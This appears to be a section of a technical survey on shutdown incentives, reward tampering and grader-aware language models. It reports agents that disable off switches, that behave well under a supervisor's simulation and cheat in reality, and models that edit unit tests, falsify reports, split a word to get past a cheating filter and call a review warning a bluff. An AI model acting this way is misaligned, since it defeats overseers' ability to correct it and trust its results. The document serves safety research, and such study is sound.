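Their starting point is the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, probabilities $P_S(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state s' after action a in state s, a reward function R(s,a), and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. A modified-action Markov decision process adds one component,

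$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s),$$

the probability that action a takes place in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without overrides this is simply π(a | s). If a supervisor forbids some actions, $P_A$ gives them probability zero and scales up the rest. Because $P_A$ can depend on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who examines the agent's neural network and lets it proceed only if satisfied. The same component covers worn motors and other damage that makes a robot do something it did not choose.

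An agent can adapt to overrides in two ways. It can steer towards states where overrides are rarer, for instance by hiding from its supervisor or disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt call a preference for such policies an adversarial state incentive. It can also shape its policy to avoid triggering an override at the current step, for instance by appearing harmless to a supervisor who inspects it. They call this an adversarial policy incentive. As evidence that the danger is real, they cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a filter on its actions.

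Whether an agent adapts depends on the causal structure that its learning algorithm takes for granted, which may differ from the process that generates its experience. Three of the four algorithms they analyse estimate Q(s,a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. All three use an equation of the form

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, E_{s'}[\text{value of } s'],$$

and they differ only in how they value the next state:

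- Q-learning uses the value of the best action there, $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$.
- Virtual Sarsa uses the value of an action drawn from the agent's own policy, whether or not that action takes place.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the value of the action that does take place, after any override.

The fourth algorithm, an evolution strategy, has no such equation. It tries out whole policies and keeps the ones that earn most.

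| Algorithm | Implicit assumption about overrides | What it converges to | Adversarial incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | There are none | The best policy for an environment without overrides | Neither |
| Virtual Sarsa | There are none | The same | Neither |
| Empirical Sarsa | They affect later actions but not the present one | A solution of its own equations, if one exists | State only |
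| Evolution strategy | None; only total reward counts | The best policy given the overrides, unless the search gets stuck | Both |

The proof for Q-learning is short because $P_A$ doesn't appear in its equation and so cannot affect the solution. Langlois and Everitt prove that the three Q-based algorithms converge if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, which overrides can prevent. Empirical Sarsa may have nothing to converge to. If the supervisor intervenes only when the policy is certain to choose a particular action, that action can look best until the agent commits to it, and then look worse.

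### The robot's button as an override

The robot with the button fits this model. It first leaves or disables the button, and then chooses between "continue", which finishes the task for a reward of 10, and "stop", which earns nothing. While the button works, a press turns "continue" into "stop" one time in five. (Discounting makes no difference here.)

Q-learning credits each result to the action that took place. When the button is pressed, that action is "stop", so the robot correctly learns that "stop" earns 0, and its estimate for "continue" stays at 10. It values leaving the button alone at the higher of these two estimates, which is 10, and disabling the button at 9. A trained Q-learning robot therefore behaves like the optimistic robot, even after thousands of shutdowns and an average reward of 8.

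Empirical Sarsa learns to favour disabling the button because it averages over the actions that took place, which gives 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The evolution strategy also learns to favour disabling it, by comparing average rewards of 8 and 9. Both learn the same behaviour as the experienced robot without needing a concept of shutdown.

This result depends on how the training data record a button press. If they record that the robot chose "continue" and then halted, the press becomes part of the environment. Q-learning then values "continue" at 8 while the button works, and the robot disables the button. Langlois and Everitt point out that the experimenter can sometimes choose whether to treat the press this way. But the override can't be treated as part of the environment when it depends on more than the action the policy picks in the current state, as it does if the supervisor inspects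 the whole policy.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) redraws the diagram to separate knowing whether a particular action will be overridden from knowing how overrides work in general. It puts a chance variable, the action that takes place, between each decision and the next state. The agent does not observe this variable when it decides, so it cannot tell whether its chosen action will go through. Its policy can still depend on how overrides work in general, and an agent that ignored this would usually do worse. Q-learning does ignore it, so changing how often the supervisor intervenes doesn't change the policy it converges to.

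### What the experiments found

Langlois and Everitt tested all four algorithms in an environment where a supervisor uses a simulation to try to catch cheating. The agent chooses to work in the simulation or in reality, but 10 per cent of the time it lands in the other one. In the simulation, completing the task earns a reward of 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In reality, completing the task earns 2 and exploiting the flaw earns 3. Whenever the agent is in reality, the supervisor first runs the agent's policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3.

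They trained each algorithm 100 times for ten million steps, and every run of a given algorithm ended in the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the payoffs.

| Algorithm | Where it chooses to work | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | exploits | tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | exploits | tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
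| Evolution strategy | Reality | completes | exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that did the task in reality without cheating would average a reward of 1.8. The evolution strategy gets more than this by behaving well in the simulation and cheating in reality, though it needed far more training than the other algorithms to learn to do so. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are preferable here despite their low rewards, because their agents cheat openly, which reveals the flaw in the reward.

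Two further tests used small grid worlds adapted from earlier work by Jan Leike and colleagues. In one, a supervisor may permanently halt the agent before it reaches its goal, unless the agent first takes a detour to disable its off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky lies on the agent's path. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards random moves replace 90 per cent of the agent's actions. Agents trained with Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone and drank the whisky, while those trained with empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky.

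No algorithm did what a designer would want in both worlds. An agent that ignores overrides also ignores damage to itself, because both change which action takes place. The off-switch result for virtual Sarsa was also less clear-cut than the theory suggests. Individual runs moved between strategies, and the average rate of disabling the switch rose towards the end of training. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to a fixed learning rate, which they used because the decreasing rate in their proofs made learning too slow.

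Leike and colleagues had suspected that the important difference was between off-policy algorithms, which can learn about one policy while following another, and on-policy algorithms, which learn about the policy they follow. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning.

A final experiment uses a slot machine to separate the two adversarial incentives. Its three arms give rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the override favours the arms that the policy is least likely to select. The evolution strategy learned to select mostly the worst arm and averaged 0.55. The three Q-based algorithms always selected the best arm and averaged −0.46. Empirical Sarsa was one of them, because it accounts for overrides only at later steps. REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that adjusts the policy directly towards actions that received more reward, averaged −0.54 and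 matched none of the others. Langlois and Everitt did not explain its behaviour, which is a considerable gap because developers mostly use relatives of REINFORCE to train language models by reinforcement.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong had already proved a version of the Q-learning result in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), for interruptions that temporarily replace the agent's policy with a fixed one. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. Outdoor trips therefore average at most 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, although the human only wanted to keep it dry.

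Their remedy is to treat the interruption as part of the agent and not part of its environment. The agent follows a mixture of two policies,

$$\mathrm{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a \mid h) = \theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a \mid h) + (1 - \theta_t I(h))\,\pi(a \mid h).$$

Here h is the history so far, I(h) indicates whether something has called for an interruption, and $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$ is the policy imposed during one, such as standing still. The probability that the agent complies with such a call at time t is $\theta_t$. It stays below 1 during learning, because constant interruptions could stop the agent from exploring, and it rises to 1 in the limit. A policy π is safely interruptible if, for any I and any $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$, some such sequence of $\theta_t$ lets π become as good as the policy that would be optimal if nobody interrupted the agent again.

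Q-learning satisfies this definition. Ordinary Sarsa does not, because it learns the value of the interrupted policy, but it does if its update is changed to use an action drawn from the uninterrupted policy. Langlois and Everitt later called this version virtual Sarsa. A drawback of the guarantee is that it requires the red button to fail sometimes while the agent is still learning.

Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker form of the property for an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real machine could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that sufficiently intelligent agents must resist shutdown. The environments it considers can include the button, the wire and the human's hand, so it need not lack any variable. But it plans as though its own policy will choose all its future actions, which leaves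 out their dependence on the button, and under that assumption disabling the button gains it nothing.

### Changing what the agent wants

An agent can behave the same way even when all its beliefs are accurate. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI system guarded by someone who can detonate explosives to destroy it. Ordinarily, the system would have to take control of the explosives before it could misbehave without risking destruction. If it valued being blown up exactly as much as getting away with its plan, it would skip that step because the plan is simpler without it, and the guard could still stop the system.

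Armstrong's method adjusts the system's utility function u without requiring anyone to understand it. Let X be a chance event, with X = 1 if the explosives go off and X = 0 if they don't. For each history E up to that event, let $U(E_1)$ and $U(E_0)$ be the average utilities of what follows in the two cases. Worlds ω with X = 1 get the adjusted utility

$$v(\omega) = u(\omega) - U(E_1) + U(E_0),$$

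and all other worlds keep their old utility. The two cases are now equally good on average, and Armstrong proves that the probability of X = 1 makes no difference to what the agent does beforehand.

For the robot, X is the press. If the robot has left the button alone, a press loses it 10, so the adjustment adds 10 back. If it has disabled the button, a press changes nothing, so the adjustment is zero. The robot therefore expects 10 from leaving the button alone and 9 from disabling it, the same figures as the optimistic robot, even though it knows that the human may shut it down.

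Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, make the link between preference and belief exact. Someone who is certain that a coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. So will someone who knows the coin is fair but receives the same fixed sum whenever it lands heads, because then only the tails case depends on the bet. In general, an agent that maximises a reward R while treating an event Z as impossible behaves exactly like a well-informed agent that maximises

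$$R' = I_Z\,c + (1 - I_Z)\,R,$$

where $I_Z$ is 1 if Z happens and 0 otherwise, and c is any constant. They call this effective disbelief.

One of their examples is a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later earns money by selling drinks to anyone wearing one. Staff check only 1 per cent of customers, so the robot gives everybody a wristband. If its rewards count only when staff check, it acts as though they always will, and gives wristbands only to people it believes to be adults.

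The equivalence requires an event whose probability the agent cannot influence. Suppose the shutdown robot receives c whenever the human presses the button, and can prevent a press by distracting the human, which reduces its payoff by 1. Distraction yields 9 and doing nothing yields 8 + 0.2c, so the robot distracts the human if c is below 5. If it can also make a press certain, it will do so when c is above 10. Soares and colleagues prove general theorems of this kind. An agent will sacrifice some of its payoff to prevent a press if the payoff for shutdown is too low, or to cause one if it is too high, perhaps by deliberately doing harm to alarm its operators.

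Armstrong and O'Rourke also assume that the agent's model of the world is true. If it isn't, they say, the designer must carry out these constructions in the agent's model. The experienced robot's model doesn't include the button press, so the designer would have no event to attach the compensation to, and it would be harder to make the robot indifferent to shutdown.

### Is ignorance a good safeguard?

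Langlois and Everitt end by suggesting that designers could make agents easier to control by choosing algorithms whose built-in assumptions blind the agents to certain features of their environment. Soares and colleagues object to penalties for resisting shutdown because the agent still has a reason to search for forms of resistance that the penalties don't cover. An agent that sees no connection between the shutdown button and its goals has no such reason, and its designer doesn't have to specify everything that counts as resistance.

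The strength of the safeguard depends on where the ignorance lies. If it is only a gap in the agent's beliefs, a small amount of learning can undo it. The optimistic robot will disable the button once it believes that doing so would remove a risk of failure greater than 10 per cent. The fatalistic robot will do so once it believes that disabling the button raises its completion rate from 80 to above 90 per cent. If the fatalistic robot breaks the button by accident and then finishes twenty tasks in a row, it has strong evidence of this, since the chance of such a run at its old rate is about 1 per cent. A system trained on human writing has also already read about off switches. Whether capable agents can avoid representing shutdown is a separate question from whether such ignorance lasts, but a designer who relies on it has to keep the agent from learning that disabling the button helps it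 complete its tasks.

An agent's blindness to its shutdown button is more robust when it comes from the learning algorithm, because a Q-learning robot can experience any number of overrides without adapting to them. It still depends on which algorithm is used and how the training data record button presses. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether some algorithms, such as those that search directly over policies, could easily be made safely interruptible. The evolution strategy searches this way, and it learned to disable its off switch.

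Of these approaches, indifference is the most robust to new knowledge, since the agent may know everything about the button. But Armstrong notes that the correction can break down if the agent becomes able to predict the event, because the correction then has to use the average utility of worlds the agent considers impossible. He therefore recommends using something like a quantum measurement for the event. He also warns that a system that rewrites itself may not keep the correction intact. Armstrong and O'Rourke find a similar problem with a related method that compensates an agent for a change of reward function. The agent would expect neither to gain nor to lose by deleting the compensation. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive implementation of indifference that gives a system, on shutdown, the value it expected when it reached the point where the button could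 stop it. Such a system may still gain by avoiding that point altogether, or by turning itself into an agent without a button.

Neither ignorance of the button nor indifference to it gives the agent a reason to look after it, which seems to be the hardest objection to answer. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists requirements for an agent that switches goals on command. The first is that the agent wants to preserve the button, and not preventing or causing a press comes later. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, note that indifferent agents need not preserve equipment that only matters during shutdown, make sure they receive the right instruction, or avoid creating helpers that ignore instructions. Orseau and Armstrong raise a related difficulty about scheduled interruptions. If an operator stops a robot every night at two, the robot should put down whatever it is carrying at five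 to two, but an agent that plans as though it will never stop has no reason to do so.

Ignorance of the button also helps only when shutdown doesn't need the agent's cooperation. Carey and Everitt's model of shutdown separates the human's request, the agent's decision whether to obey it, and the shutdown itself. Their example is a chatbot that could respond to a user's goodbye by opening a new window. Cutting the power bypasses the agent's decision, so an ignorant agent will shut down as long as the switch works. But when shutdown depends on that decision, an agent with no variable for the request or the shutdown can't decide to obey.

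Causal indifference, a method Carey and Everitt credit to Jessica Taylor, partly fixes this problem. The agent evaluates its plans as though an outside intervention had set the instruction, so it gains nothing by influencing the human but has to be ready for either instruction. Suppose the robot gives a press a fixed weight of 0.2 in its planning and gets a reward of 10 for shutting down properly when the press comes. Suppose also that its cable is loose. Its expected reward is 8 if it does nothing and 9.9 if it repairs the cable, after subtracting 0.1 for the repair, so it repairs the cable. It gains nothing by distracting the human, because the weight stays at 0.2 whatever the human does. Carey and Everitt add that such an agent still has no incentive to keep the human properly informed. The method also requires the agent's graph to contain both the press and the shutdown, so it does not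 work for an agent kept ignorant of them.

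## An agent that does not separate reward from the task

An agent trained on reward may never learn that it has a shutdown button, but it always learns something that correlates with reward. That may be the task its designer intended, the reward itself, or a single concept of success that covers both.

### One notion of success

Take a robot that packs boxes. A camera and a program, which together make up the counter, count the packed boxes and write the number in a log. That number is the robot's reward. In the designer's graph, the robot's decision reaches the reward by two routes:

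- Decision → Boxes → Reward
- Decision → Counter → Reward

Boxes is the value of the task, Counter is the state of the measuring process (intact or altered), and Reward is the utility. The designer draws three nodes because the robot can raise its reward either by packing boxes or by altering the counter, which packs no boxes.

| Action | Task value | Reward | Occurred in training |
|---|---|---|---|
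| Idle | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Work | 8 | 8 | yes |
| Tamper with the counter | 0 | 10 | no |

A robot that knew all this and maximised reward would tamper with the counter. It would have an instrumental control incentive on Counter, because an intact counter would count no boxes and enter 0 instead of 10. It would have no such incentive on Boxes, because the altered counter enters 10 however many boxes there are.

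In training, though, the log always matched the boxes, so a robot with one variable, Success, in place of Boxes and Reward would have predicted every episode perfectly. Once it finds out about tampering, its choice depends on how it recognises success. If it recognises success by seeing packed boxes, it expects 0 from tampering and keeps working. If it uses the number in the log, it expects 10 and tampers. The robot that tampers does not intend to falsify anything, at least in Ward and colleagues' sense, because its graph contains no true count that the log could differ from.

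More training of the same kind cannot settle which it will be. Let T be the hypothesis that success means packed boxes, and L the hypothesis that it means the number in the log. Both predict the training data D equally well, so

$$\frac{P(L \mid D)}{P(T \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid L)}{P(D \mid T)} \cdot \frac{P(L)}{P(T)} = \frac{P(L)}{P(T)}.$$

An agent that weighed the two hypotheses would finish training with the same odds it started with. If it gave L a probability of q, it would expect 10q from tampering and 8 from working, so it would tamper if q were above 0.8. A neural network may not weigh hypotheses, and may instead rely on whichever cue was easier to learn.

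A robot with separate variables for the boxes and the log can still be unsafe. It may want a high number in the log, and if so, it will tamper with the log even though it knows it has packed nothing.

Suppose the camera fails one day, and the log shows 3 boxes when the robot packed 8. The robot can now learn that the boxes and the log are different things. But its reward that day is 3, so the same episode also teaches it that reward depends on the log. To teach it that reward depends on the boxes, somebody has to count them and correct the reward.

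### Reward tampering as a series of diagrams

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use influence diagrams to work out which agent designs have an incentive to tamper. They distinguish the reward function the designer intends, with parameters $\Theta_*$, from the one the machine implements at time t, with parameters $\Theta_t$. In state $S_t$ the agent observes the first of these rewards, and the designer intends the second:

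$$R_t = R(S_t; \Theta_t), \qquad R^*_t = R(S_t; \Theta_*).$$

In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a grid. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial reward function gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent passes the square where the user stands, the user corrects both numbers. Two other squares each flip the sign of one number when the agent steps on them. An ordinary reinforcement learner sets both numbers to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. The diagram shows its incentive as a path from the first action through the next reward function to the next reward, $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$.

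Everitt and colleagues point out that a standard Markov decision process does not contain enough information to show that this is tampering. Someone has to decide which part of the environment counts as the reward function. An agent whose world model has no such division treats stepping on one of those squares like any other move that leads to more reward.

Their first remedy, which they trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is for the agent to score imagined futures with its current reward function. At time k, it maximises the sum of $R(S_t; \Theta_k)$ over later times t. A change to the reward function no longer affects these scores directly, but it still affects what the agent will do later, and designs differ in how they treat that effect.

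The paper calls an agent "TI-considering" (TI stands for time-inconsistency) if it takes future changes to its reward function into account. Such an agent has an incentive to preserve its present reward function so that its future actions will serve its present aims, through the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$. In the grid, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as though its present reward function will govern all its later actions. It doesn't avoid the user, who corrects its reward function, so it ends up gathering diamonds.

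### Changes that an agent does not foresee, and changes it disregards

The diagram for the second kind of agent contains the later reward functions, but they have no path to the rewards it maximises. The agent's earlier name, "corruption unaware", suggests that it doesn't know its reward function can change, but an agent that fails to foresee a change has no variable for the later reward function in its graph.

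Like the robots that knew nothing of shutdown, a packing robot that has never seen its counter change leaves the counter alone only until it learns that changing it can raise its reward, perhaps by knocking it and getting a reward of 10. A robot that scores every future with the intact counter's program would still give 0 to a future in which the program is altered and no boxes are packed, however much it learns about altering programs.

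That protection works only if the robot's world model predicts the state of the boxes separately from the number that will appear in the log. A robot that predicts only Success has no predicted state of the boxes to apply the old program to. The robot that fails to foresee changes doesn't need separate predictions.

Everitt and colleagues also assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read the function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The rewards must also depend on the state of the world and not on what the reward function is. For the agent that takes changes into account, they also assume that the reward function carries no information about the world. Otherwise the agent might alter the function just to learn from the user's reaction.

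Two other designs are meant to give the agent a reward function it cannot influence. In direct learning, the intended reward function is a hidden variable, and whatever the user does or says is evidence about it. In the counterfactual design, the agent predicts which reward function the user would have installed if the agent had followed some fixed, safe policy, and maximises that function.

| Design | Behaviour in the grid | What the agent's model has to contain |
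|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learner | Rewards itself for both, collects both | How actions lead to reward |
| Present reward function, changes considered | Avoids the user, gathers rocks | States, later reward functions and their effect on later actions |
| Present reward function, changes disregarded | Accepts correction, gathers diamonds | States, separate from reward |
| Direct learning | Visits the user, then gathers diamonds | The intended reward function, and how the user's data depend on it |
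| Counterfactual | Gathers diamonds | How the user would have updated the reward function under the safe policy |

Direct learning has the merged-variable problem because the agent never observes the intended reward. It cannot learn from data how the user's behaviour depends on that reward, so the designer has to specify the relationship. If the designer gets it wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. The counterfactual design avoids this problem if the user's updates follow stable rules that the agent can learn, but an agent built this way may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

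### When the agent fools the camera

The robot could also leave the program alone and tamper by holding a picture of ten packed boxes in front of the camera. Scoring the future with the present program doesn't prevent this, because the present program would count the boxes in the picture and enter 10. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, tampering with the input of the reward function. In their grid version, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its own camera lens.

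One solution, from Bill Hibbard, is to compute reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the camera image. A robot that has just put up a picture believes there are no boxes behind it, so its reward is 0. The agent then has to disregard changes to its predictive model, for the same reasons as before, and the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly.

The beliefs must also represent the boxes. Everitt and colleagues note that tracking the task helps a model trained to predict future observations only if some possible observation would reveal how the task is going. Their grid meets this condition because the agent starts with a clear view and can restore it by adding a fifth picture, which removes them all. If nobody ever looked behind the picture, a model could predict every future image without any variable for the real boxes.

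### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a general way to remove an agent's incentive to influence a chosen variable. They call a variable "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to manipulate harmfully. Their main example is a user's preferences, which a content recommender might shift to make the user more predictable. Designers would struggle to say which preferences a user ought to have, so Farquhar and colleagues would rather give the recommender no reason to influence them.

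The method turns the thought experiment with two copies of the decision, which earlier served to detect an incentive, into an objective. The copy that feeds the delicate variable Z is stuck at a default action $\bar a$, and the other copy is free. The agent chooses the action a that maximises

$$E\left[U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\right],$$

the utility it would get from a if Z took the value it would have had under the default. With no path left from the decision through Z to utility, no incentive on Z remains. The designer has to choose the default, for instance by simulating a trusted policy or by freezing Z at its present value.

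In one example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing in it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and gets 10. If the objective treats the person's position as the delicate variable and freezes it at "on the path", the short way has an expected reward of 0, so the agent takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, because the objective stops it only from using the person's position as a means to the reward.

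For the packing robot, the delicate variable is Counter, and the default action is to work, which leaves the counter intact. Working then scores 8, and tampering scores 0 because an intact counter would register no boxes.

The same method fails when the robot's model has a merged variable, Success, instead of a separate counter. If the designer freezes Success at its default value, every action scores 8 and the robot has no reason to pack anything. Freezing Reward would fail for the same reason, because Reward also lies on the route through the boxes. But if the designer leaves Success free, a robot that recognises success by the log expects 10 from tampering. The method works only if the counter is its own variable in the model, so Farquhar and colleagues assume that the state is already divided into a delicate and a robust part.

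The path-specific objective makes a difference if the packing robot computes it when choosing what to do, or if the robot's training includes tampering. In the original training episodes, the counter was always intact, so the objective gives 0 for idling and 8 for working, the same scores as in the log. A robot that learned only from those scores could end up with the same merged variable as before.

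An agent with no incentive to influence a variable can still change it as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. Over 100 runs, it slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but preferences still drifted, as they did even when the recommendations were random. The method is safe only if the delicate variable is "stable", meaning that an agent with no incentive to influence it is unlikely to harm it. They admit that stability is hard to prove, but think it may be reasonable to assume for something as easy to isolate as a reward function's implementation.

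### How to test a trained model

An experimenter can run a version of the packing robot's test on a language model by changing what the model believes about the log. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader (the automated process that scores a model's answers in training) rewards one coding style, and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents swap the two preferences. None of the documents shows an AI system acting on either preference. The researchers then measured how much more often a model used a style when its documents described the grader, rather than OpenAI's leadership, as favouring it.

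A model with a single variable for what people want from it gets the same contradictory information from both sets of documents, so swapping the names should make little difference. A large gap in the grader's favour means that the model distinguishes the grader from the leadership and follows the grader. A small gap could mean that the model has merged the grader and the leadership, that it gives them equal weight, or that it failed to recall the documents during the task, which happened often in some of the test environments.

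The documents have to set the two against each other because of a result from a simpler experiment. A model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law preferred a certain style, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. Højmark and colleagues call this "belief transfer". The model's behavior looks the same as it would with a merged concept, although its reasoning mentioned both parties.

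To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. The test identified the right party for the grader and leadership versions. For the users version, the results leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks, which the researchers attribute to weak training of that version.

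### Results that fit a merged concept

Beliefs about the grader had fairly small effects on a model early in its training and on a model that had learned to cheat, apparently without thinking about graders. To study the first, Højmark and colleagues used intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, from before any safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, and then finds that it cannot finish its work without it. This time the documents described a conflict between completing tasks and honesty. An early version of o3 broke its promise 40 per cent of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded completion and the leadership wanted honesty, and 24 per cent of the time if it believed the reverse.

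For the second, they tested a version of Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with unit tests (small programs that check whether code works). It had learned to pass the tests by editing their files. The gap in its use of one coding style, averaged over three opponents of the grader, rose from 2 percentage points before that training to 15 after it. So a model can learn to cheat a grader while remaining fairly indifferent to the grader's other preferences. But the documents concerned OpenAI's grader, whose preferences Kimi had no particular reason to follow.

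Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained the same two base models on a wide range of coding environments where cheating was rewarded. They conclude that the models learned a set of tricks and only a slight drive to use them, rather than a general drive to pursue reward. A general drive should have produced fairly even gains across new environments with a reward to exploit. Instead, the models did well in environments that resembled their training and often gave up after one attempt in others. In a maze environment, they could have found and exploited a file containing the reward function, but they rarely looked for it.

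A model can learn ways to cheat on tests without having a concept of the grader. It may have learned that reading the test file and returning the expected output is how one completes a coding task. Kimi's most common trick was to write the expected outputs into its code, and Yudelson and Ivanov never saw it write that it was going to cheat.

Even so, some of what these models did does not fit well with a concept that fully merges reward and task. Kimi once split a forbidden word in two to get it past a filter against cheating, which suggests some notion of a checker. The trained gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so, and it is hard to cheat at a task without some idea of how to do it properly. When the researchers added an instruction forbidding cheating halfway through training, the rate of cheating fell for a while and then recovered, so the training had not erased the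 distinction between cheating and doing the task properly.

Success at cheating is poor evidence of whether a model separates reward from the task. Yudelson and Ivanov's models also cheated more than the originals on *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a set of coding tasks altered so that a model can pass only by exploiting the tests. A pass shows that the model put the tests ahead of the instructions, but it could do so whether it treats reward and the task as one concept or two.

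### Results that fit explicit reasoning about the grader

On the promise task, a late version of o3 from the same training run broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. This gap was much larger than the early version's. In one case, the late version's written reasoning included the leadership's view that any broken commitment is a failure, then the fact that the grader runs unit tests, and then a plan for the deception. The gap was also much larger in the late version on a second task, in which the model can falsify regulatory reports.

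Coding style showed the same trend. Across four versions of o3 and 14 sets of tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew over training, whether the documents set the grader against users, the leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of those other three against each other, the gap changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become better at absorbing documents about authorities in general. Redwood's cheating version of gpt-oss-120b reached an average gap of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. These are short programming tasks, and the trend over training comes from a single run.

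*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* shows the conflict in a very simple form. The prompt asks the model for a number and gives an instruction about odd and even numbers, but a hint indicates that disobeying the instruction will earn reward. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than the early version or the released model. It did so even when the hint was in Brainfuck, a programming language known for being hard to read. It still sometimes followed the hint when the prompt said the developers did not want this. When the prompt warned that humans would review such cases, the model sometimes reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

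*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, reports how often o3 wrote about scoring and oversight without anybody planting beliefs about them in it. Over a training run that included no alignment training, the share of alignment tests in which the model remarked that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Broader reasoning about scoring and oversight also increased on ordinary engineering tasks. The model increasingly used words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" for something outside the story in the prompt. But it used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably, and often did not distinguish training from evaluation. It seems to have separated the task from its measurement, but not to have distinguished the parts of the measurement as a designer would.

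Similar hints appear in other models. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) collected 80 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they expressed awareness of an automated evaluator. It used 60 pairs to find a corresponding direction in the models' internal activity, and that direction correctly classified the other 20. The models can evidently represent being checked, but a test on sentences doesn't show that they use the concept when they act. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) reports that the model tends to reason about how its outputs will be graded, with apparently modest effects on its behaviour.

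Safety training reduced reasoning about oversight in some settings but not in others. On the report-falsification task, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that such reasoning fell from 54.9 per cent of cases at the end of o3's capabilities training to 2.7 per cent in the released model, while misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. On a coding task that was impossible to complete honestly, the reasoning barely changed, from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. They could not tell whether the model now behaved well on the report task for good reasons or had stopped writing down its bad reasons.

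Models sometimes reason about the grader without writing it down. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary of Anthropic's findings, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in a later model, Claude Fable 5, during training tasks, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, so at least part of its performance had depended on that representation.

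## Which incentive conclusions survive a wrong or coarser graph

A designer who cannot see inside an agent's world model will rarely draw exactly the right graph. Some conclusions about incentives still hold, depending on the kind of mistake. An extra arrow usually does less harm than a missing one, and mistakes about what the agent observes have different effects from mistakes about what it can influence.

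Here, "the correct graph" means the graph the designer is trying to draw, whether that is the agent's or the environment's, because the same arguments apply to both.

### Extra arrows cause false alarms

Suppose the designer of the robot with the shutdown button wrongly thinks the robot can distract the human, and so draws an arrow from Decision to Press. The path test then shows a possible control incentive on Press when there is none.

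If the designer's graph contains every arrow in the correct graph plus some extra ones, it cannot omit a control incentive. It contains every directed path in the correct graph, so if it has no directed path from the decision through X to utility, the correct graph has none either.

A similar argument covers the tests for value of information, value of control and response incentives, provided the extra arrow does not point into the decision. The theorems in *Agent Incentives* apply to every model compatible with a graph, and in a compatible model a variable need not depend on all of its parents. The model in which Press does not depend on Decision is therefore compatible with the designer's graph, so the theorems apply to it.

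An agent that knows less than its designer is fairly easy to deal with. If the agent's graph has the same variables and observations as the designer's but only some of its arrows, the designer may expect attempts at control that never happen, but will not overlook any that do.

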